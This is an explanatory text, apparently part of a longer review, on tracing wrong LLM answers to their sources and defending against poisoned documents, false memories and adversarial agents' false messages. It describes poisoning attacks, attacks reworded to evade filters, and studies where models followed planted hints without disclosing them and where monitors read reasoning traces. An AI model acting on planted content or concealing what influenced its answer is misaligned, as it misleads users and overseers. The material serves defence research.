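*Shapley values*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divide the total shift among the sources. The idea is to take every order in which one could add the sources, record how much v rises when a given source joins, and average over the orders. For n sources, the value of source i is

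φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other sources and |S| is the number of sources in it. The values always add up to the total shift.

With two sources, the Shapley value is the average of necessity and sufficiency. It is therefore 0.40 for every source in the table above, so an investigator can't use it to determine whether removing one source is enough. The value is also split among pages that repeat the same claim. If any one of five such pages produces the full shift of 0.80, each gets only 0.16, so someone looking for one large value may overlook all five.

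An exact calculation requires v for every subset of the n sources, or 2ⁿ conditions. Five sources require 32 conditions, ten require 1,024 and twenty require over a million. At 20 runs per condition, ten sources take more than 20,000 runs. Researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders or subsets instead. ContextCite's additive equation is a similar shortcut, and it also splits the credit between redundant sentences.

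### False claims on a shared message board

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) tested a method for finding a small group of messages whose removal changes an agent's decision. The method scores the necessity and sufficiency of each message, shortlists up to eight, and tests every combination of them. If removing any of these combinations fails to change the decision, the method uses a larger group from an earlier search. For N messages, it needs at most 6N + 258 model evaluations. A board of 50 messages therefore needs at most 558, compared with about 10¹⁵ for exact Shapley values.

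One experiment used logs from Terrarium, a test environment where agents schedule meetings through shared message boards. Adversarial agents had falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where another agent had accepted this claim, Chidichimo asked that agent again whether the participant was travelling, with different messages removed.

| Messages removed | False answers |
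|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| Random messages, as many as the method selected | 41% |
| Messages with the highest individual scores, same number | 4% |
| The method's selection (8.2 of 16.8 on average) | 2% |

Removing the single most necessary message was less effective than removing about eight messages at random. Chidichimo classified 188 of the 220 cases as redundant and none as joint, which explains why leave-one-out did so badly.

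The last two rows are almost the same, so testing combinations added little once the number of messages to remove was known. The first row shows why each condition needs repeated runs. All of these agents had originally accepted the false claim, but only 58% of the new answers repeated it when no messages were removed.

In a separate test on 1,670 constructed conversations, the removals selected by Chidichimo's method cut rule violations from 93% to 6%. Removals based on estimated Shapley values cut them to 21% with the same amount of computation. But on the two tasks held back for testing, the Shapley estimates identified the exact group of planted messages 74% of the time when given its size, compared with 69% for Chidichimo's method. A method that is better at choosing what to remove is therefore not necessarily better at identifying which messages contributed.

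The method can label sources "redundant" even when their effects are not sub-additive in log-odds. It measures log-odds in bits and limits them to between 0 and 4, so all odds above 16 to 1 count the same. In the Australian example, one source alone gives 3.2 bits and both together give the maximum of 4, so the method would label the note and the claim redundant even though their effects add exactly.

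### Tracing a wrong answer to a document

*Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) scores each retrieved document by how consistent it makes the model's answers. It measures consistency using the *semantic entropy* of several sampled answers, which is low when the answers agree in meaning.

Influence score = entropy with all documents − entropy with this document alone

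In one experiment, researchers replaced one of five retrieved documents with a poisoned one and collected 3,000 wrong answers. The poisoned document had the highest influence score in 86% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance, and was always among the top three. However, prompting a model to identify the poisoned document worked almost as well, succeeding in 73% to 87% of cases across models and datasets, compared with 77% to 92% for the influence score. One published figure must be wrong, because the poisoned document is reported as ranking in the top two less often than it ranked first.

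The entropy with all documents present is the same whichever document is being scored, so the ranking depends only on how the model answers with each document alone. Like sufficiency, the score should then still work when several documents make the same claim. But it ignores which answer the model gives, so an honest document with a clear answer could rank as high as a poisoned one. Some document also ranks first even when none is poisoned. Every case had exactly one poisoned document, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose the number to remove.

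A method based on individual words has the opposite limitation of depending on several poisoned documents making the same claim. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's gradients to find the tokens in each document that most affect how the model begins its answer. The method raises an alarm if the same tokens recur across several documents and a second check confirms this. The table shows average results for three small open models, with the same settings throughout.

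| Documents retrieved | Poisoned documents | Poisoned sets detected | False alarms on clean sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 58% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 85% |

When one document in five was poisoned, the method raised an alarm no more often than when none were. Looser settings raised detection to 68%, but the method then identified the target answer in only 8% of cases, so most of those alarms pointed to the wrong words. Retrieving more documents increased false alarms because unrelated documents often share words by chance.

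Agreement among clean documents can also trigger a false alarm. On 17 questions where at least three clean documents supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. Even at the 13% rate, the method would raise about 15 false alarms for every real one if one document set in a hundred were poisoned. Chen and colleagues recommend it only for initial screening.

### Why asking the model is unreliable

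Asking the model what influenced it, or reading its reasoning, would take much less work. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put hints favouring wrong options into multiple-choice questions and searched the step-by-step reasoning of 11 models for any mention of them. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials.

| Hint | Mentioned | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook gives this answer | 71.8% | 40.9% |
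| A domain expert marked it | 56.4% | 14.5% |
| Most respondents chose it | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| A user who is usually right believes it | 43.6% | 45.5% |
| Metadata mark it as verified | 40.0% | 15.5% |
| A system message confirms it | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| A label says "high confidence" | 36.4% | 11.8% |

The user's opinion is the most worrying case, because models followed it most often and left it unmentioned more than half the time. But we wouldn't expect a model to mention a hint it ignored, so these figures don't measure how often models concealed a hint's influence. The measurement is also crude, because Mehta detected mentions automatically from words such as "notice" and "observe", which can appear in ordinary reasoning, and nobody checked the results by hand.

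When Mehta asked models afterwards whether they had noticed the hint, they said yes in 99.4% of responses. This is weak evidence, because models told in advance to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of questions that contained none, and Mehta did not test the follow-up question on questions without hints. The advance instruction also raised the share of answers that matched the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%, so looking for an influence this way can strengthen it.

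Linzmayer and Elhadad provide better evidence on disclosure, because a human annotator closely agreed with their automatic labels on a sample. On 1,153 of their medical questions, they checked whether each model's visible response mentioned the false cue, and how often the model chose the target answer when the response didn't mention the cue. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Bare answer not mentioned | Target chosen when not mentioned | Fabricated evidence not mentioned | Target chosen when not mentioned |
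|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 73 | 88 | 10 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 72 | 54 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 61 | 52 | 2 |

When a response doesn't mention a cue, the model has usually chosen the target if the cue was a bare answer, but has usually resisted the cue if it was fabricated evidence. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of cue was present can't draw either conclusion.

A model's reasoning trace, when available, is more informative than its visible response. The two open models failed to mention the cue in only 2% to 19% of their traces, but GPT-5.4's provider withholds its traces. A second model, used as a monitor, caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's corrupted decisions by reading its traces, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% of any model's corrupted decisions by reading the visible responses. Both detection rates are probably optimistic, because the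 researchers developed the monitor's instructions on the same data.

A trace can carry a cue's influence without ever mentioning the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from DeepSeek, cut each off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. The chance of the target answer typically reached one half about a third of the way through the trace when the cue was fabricated evidence, and almost three quarters of the way through when it was a bare answer. The test had no clean traces for comparison, so the later rise may only reflect when models normally settle on an answer.

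Asking a different model to read the whole conversation seems more promising. In Chidichimo's constructed conversations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 cases. In conversations generated by agents, removing the messages it identified cut violations to 9%, the same as Chidichimo's method, but GPT-6 Astra picked out twice as many messages (an average of 5.4 versus 2.7). A model's reading of a conversation can identify relevant messages without showing which ones the deciding model's answer depended on.

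### The misattribution gap

An investigation can also go wrong because the real source is not among the candidates it considers. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a *misattribution gap*, in which a false memory entry makes an agent misbehave, but its operators may blame the model, retrain it and leave the entry in place. In their tests, a document that looked like company policy led agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports that should not contain them.

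The paper applied three automated attribution methods to 64 of these failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's headline claim that the attribution system "confidently blamed the model" in all 64 failures is true of only one method.

More importantly, the model caused none of the failures in the test. A method that attributes every failure to the memory would therefore score 100%, and one that attributes every failure to the model would score zero, although neither can tell the two causes apart. The reported p-value of 5 × 10⁻²² doesn't address this problem because its calculation assumes that the 64 errors are independent, while a method with a fixed bias repeats the same error every time.

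Ahad and colleagues also argue that a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. This is a good reason not to rely on auditing the model alone, but an investigator can also read and edit the memory. In 59 of 65 tests, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning. When the researchers removed memory entries one at a time and reran the agents, they found the responsible entry in 21 of 24 usable scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 clean ones.

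Each of those scenarios had only one planted entry, which is where leave-one-out works best. In the three failures, the agent kept producing patient identifiers after the entry was removed. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to pick up such identifiers from the clinical vocabulary of earlier reports, which the system had saved to memory. If so, the saved reports had become a redundant source.

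It is unclear how often operators make this mistake in practice. Ahad and colleagues cite the 31 companies in Microsoft's review as organisations caught in a cycle of retraining, but those companies were trying to place entries in other people's assistants. The 64 constructed cases show that a diagnosis can fail when nobody tests the memory, but not how common such failures are.

### A working order of tests

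1. Save the exact context, including retrieved entries and tool results, and rerun it unchanged at least 20 times. If the wrong answer appears only some of the time, the later tests have to compare rates.

2. List the suspects. The model's reasoning, document scores and a second model's reading of the conversation can all add suspects, but a source should stay on the list even if none of them points to it.

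3. Remove all the suspects at once and put neutral filler in their place. If the wrong answer is just as common, the cause is the model's prior or a source missing from the list.

4. Test each suspect alone, then remove each from the full context. With five suspects, this takes 12 conditions, including all and none, instead of 32. High sufficiency with low necessity suggests redundancy, and the reverse suggests that several sources have to be present together. Keep the retrieved entries fixed when removing a hint, because the hint may have helped the system find them.

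5. If no single removal is enough, remove suspected copies as a group, then test combinations of the strongest remaining suspects. Include the model's own earlier replies. In Chidichimo's simulated work tasks, the explanation directly included another agent's message in 74% of violations. This rose to 95% after tracing the deciding agent's earlier replies back to the messages behind them.

6. Confirm the chosen removal on new runs, alongside a random removal of the same size, and check the removed content against an outside source. A removal test finds what supports an answer, whether or not it is true. When Chidichimo applied the method to correct votes in a game about finding impostors, the removals cut those votes from 92% to 54%.

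## Defending against several sources at once

A defence tries to prevent a wrong answer, whereas tracing an error to its source helps only after the model has given one. A defence can act when the system saves a memory, retrieves documents or chooses which memories to use, or it can act inside the model. Most tests of these defences put the false content in only one channel, so a good result may not hold when the same claim also arrives through another.

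### Checking a memory before saving it

An assistant that takes notes on a conversation may write down something the conversation doesn't support, such as a graduation year of 2015 when the user said 2012. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) adds a check before the system saves a note. A language model reads the proposed note alongside its source and rates from 0 to 1 how well the source supports it. The model does this five times, and the system saves the note only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

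Zhang and Li tested the check on equal numbers of true and false facts. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-32B as the checker. The rate for false facts can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Test material | True facts saved | False facts saved | False share of saved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 100% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Chats about the speakers' lives | 93% | 54% | 36.7% |
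| Very long conversations | 58% | 30% | 34.1% |

In the chats, the check lowered the false share of the saved facts from 50% to 37%, but still let through more than half of the false facts. In the long conversations, it rejected 42% of the true facts, because speakers often implied them or spread them over many turns. Llama-3.3-70B did better as the checker in the long conversations, saving 68% of the true facts and 16% of the false ones.

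The five ratings take about a third of a second per fact. A faster version reads the model's probability of answering "yes" once and takes under 30 milliseconds, but it did worse on the long conversations.

The check tests only whether a memory matches its source, so a false memory passes if the source contains the same error, such as a web page that lists Sydney as Australia's capital. In the two conversation tests, the system also compared each new claim with its existing memory, where the experimenters had already placed the correct fact. If the memory had held an earlier copy of the false claim, the check might have accepted the new copy and rejected the truth. The check could catch a tentative remark that the system has rewritten as a fact, but keeping the hedged wording avoids that problem with less work.

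### Filtering retrieved documents

Bin Munir and colleagues propose TRIS, a defence that removes suspicious documents after the search and before the model reads them. A grouping layer sorts the documents by meaning and keeps only the largest group. An overlap layer discards documents whose opening largely repeats the question, a common sign of text written to rank highly in a search. A knowledge layer has a language model answer the question without any documents and discards documents that clearly contradict that answer. By default, the knowledge layer runs only when the other two disagree.

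With one, two, three, four and five poisoned documents per question, TRIS held the attack's success rate to 0%, 8%, 10%, 6% and 8%, compared with up to 66% without a defence. In the smaller run with 6 to 20 poisoned documents, the rate stayed at 4%, or one question in 25. In the main test, with five poisoned documents per question, TRIS raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 74%, close to the system's 76% without an attack. The grouping and overlap layers together took about 12 milliseconds per question.

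Extra copies didn't help the attacker because the overlap layer checks each document separately. It would remove all twenty documents that had the same telltale opening, but would pass all twenty if the attacker avoided that sign. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the poisoned documents this way, the attack's success rate against the grouping and overlap layers rose from 3% to 32%. Without a defence, the reworded attack succeeded on 45% of questions. Running the knowledge layer on every question reduced the success rate to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

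The filter also failed when the search returned only five documents, with attacks succeeding 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of grouping so few documents. The system's fallback may also have contributed. Five poisoned documents could fill all five places, and if the layers reject every document, TRIS passes them all to the model.

The knowledge layer depends on what the model learned in training. It made no judgement on ten questions about later events, leaving the defence to the other two layers. TRIS also inspects only retrieved documents, so it does not check for false claims in the user's message or in memory.

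### Preferring newer documents

Some false documents were true when written. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They counted an answer as poisoned if the model was right without a document and wrong after reading an outdated one.

A simple defence is to prefer the newest document. In an idealised test, where the current document carried the correct date, this rule reduced poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o and from 27 of 77 to none for a Claude model.

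A fuller test gave much weaker results. For each case, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. The system ranked documents by a mixture of similarity to the question, recency, and wording that announces a replacement. The table shows the percentage of poisoned answers before and after the system added the date rule.

| Questions and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
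| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64 → 54 | 67 → 66 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70 → 61 | 75 → 71 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 61 → 56 | 60 → 57 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62 → 53 | 49 → 51 |

Even with correct dates, more than half of the answers stayed wrong. This may be partly because the ranking formula scales recency to the collection's full range of years and gives it a weight of 0.5. In a collection covering 30 years, a document three years newer gains only 0.05, which a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

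The rule takes almost no compute to run, but someone has to maintain the dates. It does not protect against an attacker who can put today's date on a false document. If a stale memory agrees with the stale document, the rule removes only the document.

Stating when a document stopped applying works better than giving its date, at least for large models. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a question about a time either before or after the guidance changed. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B correctly switched to the new answer in 6 of 50 cases. If the prompt stated when the old guidance had ended, it switched in all 50. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved much less.

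### Choosing memories by their effect

A false memory can resemble the question as closely as a true one, so *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that selects memory entries by their effect on the answer rather than their similarity to the question. The model answers the question without any memory, then with one candidate entry, then with a slightly altered version of that entry. The system keeps the entry if it improves the answer and the altered version doesn't score higher.

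The test had 87 questions about long conversations, with 89 useful memories, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 harmful ones. Srivastava's method selected none of the harmful memories, and 82% of its answers succeeded.

However, the method measured improvement by comparing each answer with the correct one, which a deployed assistant doesn't have. It also used labels that marked the harmful memories. The result is therefore an upper limit on what such selection could achieve, not a measure of how well it would protect users. The measured effects alone would have separated the memories poorly. Useful entries raised the score by 0.307 on average, while irrelevant entries lowered it by 0.009 and harmful ones by 0.033. Only 3% of answers succeeded without memory, so a harmful entry could lower the score only slightly.

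Srivastava reports that ordinary similarity search selected harmful memories at a rate of 61%, but that average includes questions with no harmful memories. A method that exposed every memory had a rate of only 62%, so similarity search must have selected 53 of the 54 harmful memories. Yet 78% of its answers succeeded, almost as many as with the new method. Similarity search usually retrieved useful memories as well, and these seem to have outweighed the harmful ones.

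Testing ten candidate entries one at a time requires 21 extra answers before the final one. This method also gives wrong results for some combinations. It would discard two true memories that help only when read together, and a false memory would look harmless if a hint in the question already produced the same wrong answer.

### Making the model harder to persuade

Defences inside the model cover every channel at once, because they change how the model treats claims from any source. Li and colleagues tried giving the model an instruction and training it further.

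Telling Qwen3-8B, in its step-by-step reasoning mode, to answer only from its own knowledge raised its resistance to single wrong claims from 0.45 to 0.57. It accepted correct claims about as readily as before, so it evidently didn't ignore the claims altogether. The instruction is easy to add, but it makes no sense for a question whose answer is in the documents, such as the time of a train.

Instructions can also make a model more likely to give a poisoned answer. Ahmed and colleagues told models to follow the document with a date on it if it conflicted with what they knew, which is reasonable when a model's knowledge is out of date. When the document itself was outdated, the instruction raised the rate of poisoned answers from 37% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B.

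Further training had a larger effect than instructing the model to rely on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, without step-by-step reasoning, either on questions alone or on questions accompanied by every mixture of true and false claims. The last three columns show the share of correct answers.

| Training | Resistance | Acceptance | True claims only | False claims only | One of each |
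|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.92 | 96.7% | 10.7% | 59.9% |
| Questions alone | 0.31 | 0.88 | 96.7% | 21.4% | 66.5% |
| Questions with mixed claims | 0.67 | 0.65 | 89.6% | 51.7% | 73.7% |

Resistance to false claims and acceptance of corrections tend to move in opposite directions because the model can't look up which claims are true and can only weigh each one against its own answer. If training makes the model less likely to change its answer, it will reject more false claims and also more corrections. Here resistance rose by 0.49 and acceptance fell by only 0.27, so the model also got better at telling true claims from false ones.

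Whether mixed training is worthwhile depends on how many claims are false. Compared with training on questions alone, it lowers accuracy by 7.1 percentage points when the claims are true and raises it by 30.3 when they are false, so it helps overall only if more than about 19% of claims are false. If only 1% are false, accuracy falls by nearly 7 points. Mixed training would probably make an assistant less accurate if it reads a company's well-kept manuals, but it might help one that reads anonymous forum posts.

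The training changed scores on two general tests by at most about 2 points. But Li and colleagues measured resistance on new questions from the same datasets, with the same kinds of short claim, so it may not extend to long documents or stored memories. They also measured it only for single claims. The column for false claims mixes prompts that contain one false claim with prompts that contain two, so it doesn't show how much protection remains when the user's message and a document contain the same error.

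### Why a warning may not undo an error

If a system identifies false content, leaving it in place and warning the model about it may not be enough. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a difficult problem and a failed attempt at it, and asked them to check the attempt before solving the problem themselves. On 132 graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B was right 47.0% of the time without a failed attempt, 16.9% with one and 13.2% with two. Stronger models lost less accuracy. On 13 competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% with one failed attempt.

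Cheng and colleagues then stated in the prompt that the attempt was wrong and warned against copying it. On most tests, accuracy was still well below the level the model reached without seeing the attempt. The model can reject an answer and still reuse the reasoning that led to it. When it had to make 24 from four numbers, its new solutions were closer in structure to the failed attempt than the solutions it wrote without seeing that attempt.

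The exception was MMLU, a test that depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A warning may therefore work better against a false fact, such as the wrong capital for Australia, than against a faulty calculation. The experiment also used problems that strong models sometimes got wrong, and a model has less confidence in its own answers to such problems.

Some models did better when they found the error themselves. In responses that correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, the Nemotron models came close to or exceeded their clean accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its own. These responses may have come from easier problems, which would make the recovery look better than it was.

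Ahmed and colleagues found a similar gap between judging a document and answering from it. Llama-3.1-8B classified all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. When told to follow an outdated document, the model still failed on 35 of 53 questions it could answer without the document. However, it also classified 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its judgement was not very reliable.

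A system that can identify false text well enough to label it should usually remove it instead. Removing the text can still leave the error in place if the model has already reasoned from it, because the model's earlier replies may repeat the error. Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting or filtering failed attempts, and training models to start afresh after rejecting one. Both approaches helped, but neither fully restored clean accuracy.

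### When another channel supplies the same claim

A filter on one channel can work as designed and still leave the wrong answer in place. The invented example below uses the question about Australia's capital, with clean odds of 1 to 9 for Sydney. Each false document or memory multiplies those odds by four, and each true one divides them by four. The filter removes every false document but discards 20% of the true ones. Each cell gives the probability of Sydney in percent, without and with the filter.

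| | No memory | False memory | True memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 10 → 10 | 31 → 31 | 3 → 3 |
| False document | 31 → 10 | 64 → 31 | 10 → 3 |
| True document | 3 → 4 | 10 → 14 | 1 → 1 |

If an experimenter tests the filter only on false documents with no memory, it looks perfect, because it brings the probability back to the clean 10%. With a false memory as well, the probability is still 31% after filtering. With a true document and a false memory, the filter makes the result worse, because it sometimes removes the evidence that was counteracting the memory.

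Stronger sources widen the gap. If the false memory alone is enough to produce the wrong answer, the model still answers Sydney after the filter removes the document, and someone counting answers would conclude that the filter does nothing.

Errors in different channels can also have the same origin. An assistant may read a false document, save its claim to memory and repeat it in a later session, when the document is no longer there for the filter to check. A poisoned memory could also weaken the filter itself. The knowledge layer in TRIS prompts a model for its own answer to the question. If the assistant's memory were in that model's context, the false claim could shape the answer, and the layer might discard true documents for contradicting that answer.

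An independent correct source doesn't have this weakness, because it makes the wrong answer less likely whichever channel the error came from. In the table, adding a true memory to a false document lowers the probability of Sydney from 31% to 10%, as much as the filter does, and nobody has to identify the false document. This effect probably explains much of the success of Srivastava's similarity search and of the agents in Kwon's experiment that could consult a correct directory.

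The correct source must be independent of the error. A second copy of the same search index will contain the same false page, and a memory that the assistant wrote after reading that page will repeat the error. A correct source also helps only if the model relies on it. In Li and colleagues' results, replacing false claims with one true and one false claim raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 before any training, but by only 1.0 after training with mixed claims. Accuracy with one of each was still higher after training, but a model that relies less on the claims it is given gains less from each correct source.

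### Two layers that fail on the same attacks

Combining two defences seems an obvious improvement, but its value depends on whether they miss the same attacks. The probability that an attack passes both layers is

P(passes both) = P(passes A) × P(passes B | passed A)

Suppose layer A lets through 10% of attacks and layer B lets through 20%. If their failures are independent, an attack has a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% chance of passing both.

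Now suppose that most attacks are crude but one in ten closely imitates a genuine document, and that imitations are hard for both layers.

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Passes A | Passes B | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Close imitation | 10% | 82% | 92% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 7.8% |

Each layer still stops the same share of attacks on average, and the layers still fail independently within each kind of attack. But almost four times as many attacks pass both layers, because an attack that has passed layer A is probably an imitation. An attacker who knows this will send only imitations, and three quarters of them will get through.

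TRIS has this kind of weakness on questions that require two steps of reasoning, where 14% of attacks still succeeded in the main test. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute most of these successes to false documents written in the style of an encyclopedia article, which can pass all three layers.

Their results for separate layers show that assuming independence can also be wrong in the other direction. The table compares the observed success of two attacks with the success expected if the layers failed independently. The stronger attack uses documents optimised against the search system.

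| Attack and layers | No defence | One layer | Other layer | Expected with both | Observed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: grouping, overlap | 67% | 33% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Stronger: grouping, knowledge | 74% | 57% | 71% | 55% | 28% |

The grouping and overlap layers together performed close to what was expected. Against the stronger attack, the grouping and knowledge layers did much better together than expected, possibly because the false documents were redundant. If two or three of five false documents are enough to mislead the model, one layer that removes some of them achieves little, but two layers that remove different ones may leave too few to mislead it. In a test on two-step questions with reworded attacks, adding the knowledge layer to the other two cut the average number of poisoned documents left in the context from 2.6 to 1.2.

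Adding another layer can also weaken the defense. With all three layers running on every document, the standard attack succeeded on 9% of questions, compared with 3% for grouping and overlap alone. On the two-step questions, the attack's success rate rose from 12% to 31%. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest that the knowledge layer discarded some genuine documents, which would leave fewer to contradict the remaining false ones.

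Components that differ in design don't necessarily fail independently. The grouping layer uses a different model from the search system to compare documents, and Bin Munir and colleagues had expected this to make the layer harder to fool. When they substituted the search system's own model, the reworded attack's success rate barely changed on single-step questions, going from 32% to 33%. On two-step questions it rose from 44% to 53%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

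### A protocol for testing a defence

The factorial design used to measure two errors can also test a defence if the defence is added as a factor. If a document and a memory can each be absent, false or true, they form nine combinations. Testing each combination with the defence off and on takes 18 conditions. Five of the combinations include at least one false source, and repeating those five with an attacker who knows the defence brings the total to 23. With 200 questions, each run five times per condition, the test needs 23,000 answers.

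- Test each source alone, with the defence off and on. This confirms that the false source has an effect to prevent, and that the defence works in the channel for which someone designed it.

- Test every combination, including channels that the defence doesn't inspect. Use the same false claim in both channels in some trials and different false claims in others. A defence may handle two unrelated errors well and still fail when they support each other.

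- Include true sources, and choose some questions that the model gets wrong without help. Otherwise a defence that rejects everything will get a perfect score. Report resistance and acceptance separately, along with the share of true memories or documents that the defence removes. Then estimate the result for a realistic proportion of false content, because a test with 50% false claims will favour a strict defence.

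- Let the attacker adapt. The attacker should know how the defence works, have a fixed number of attempts to get round it, and be free to move the claim to another channel. Record how well the adapted attack works without the defence too. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded their documents, the undefended attack became slightly weaker on single-step questions but slightly stronger on two-step ones.

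- Count failures at each stage. A wrong answer may mean that the system stored a false memory, retrieved a false document, or removed a true one, and each requires a different repair. If the defence uses dates or labels, test it with missing and incorrect ones.

- Publish the result for every cell, with the number of questions, the margin of error, and the time and cost per answer. In the example with the document filter, the average probability of Sydney across the nine cells falls from 18% to 12%. That average conceals both the 31% that remains when document and memory are false and the rise from 10% to 14% when only the memory is.
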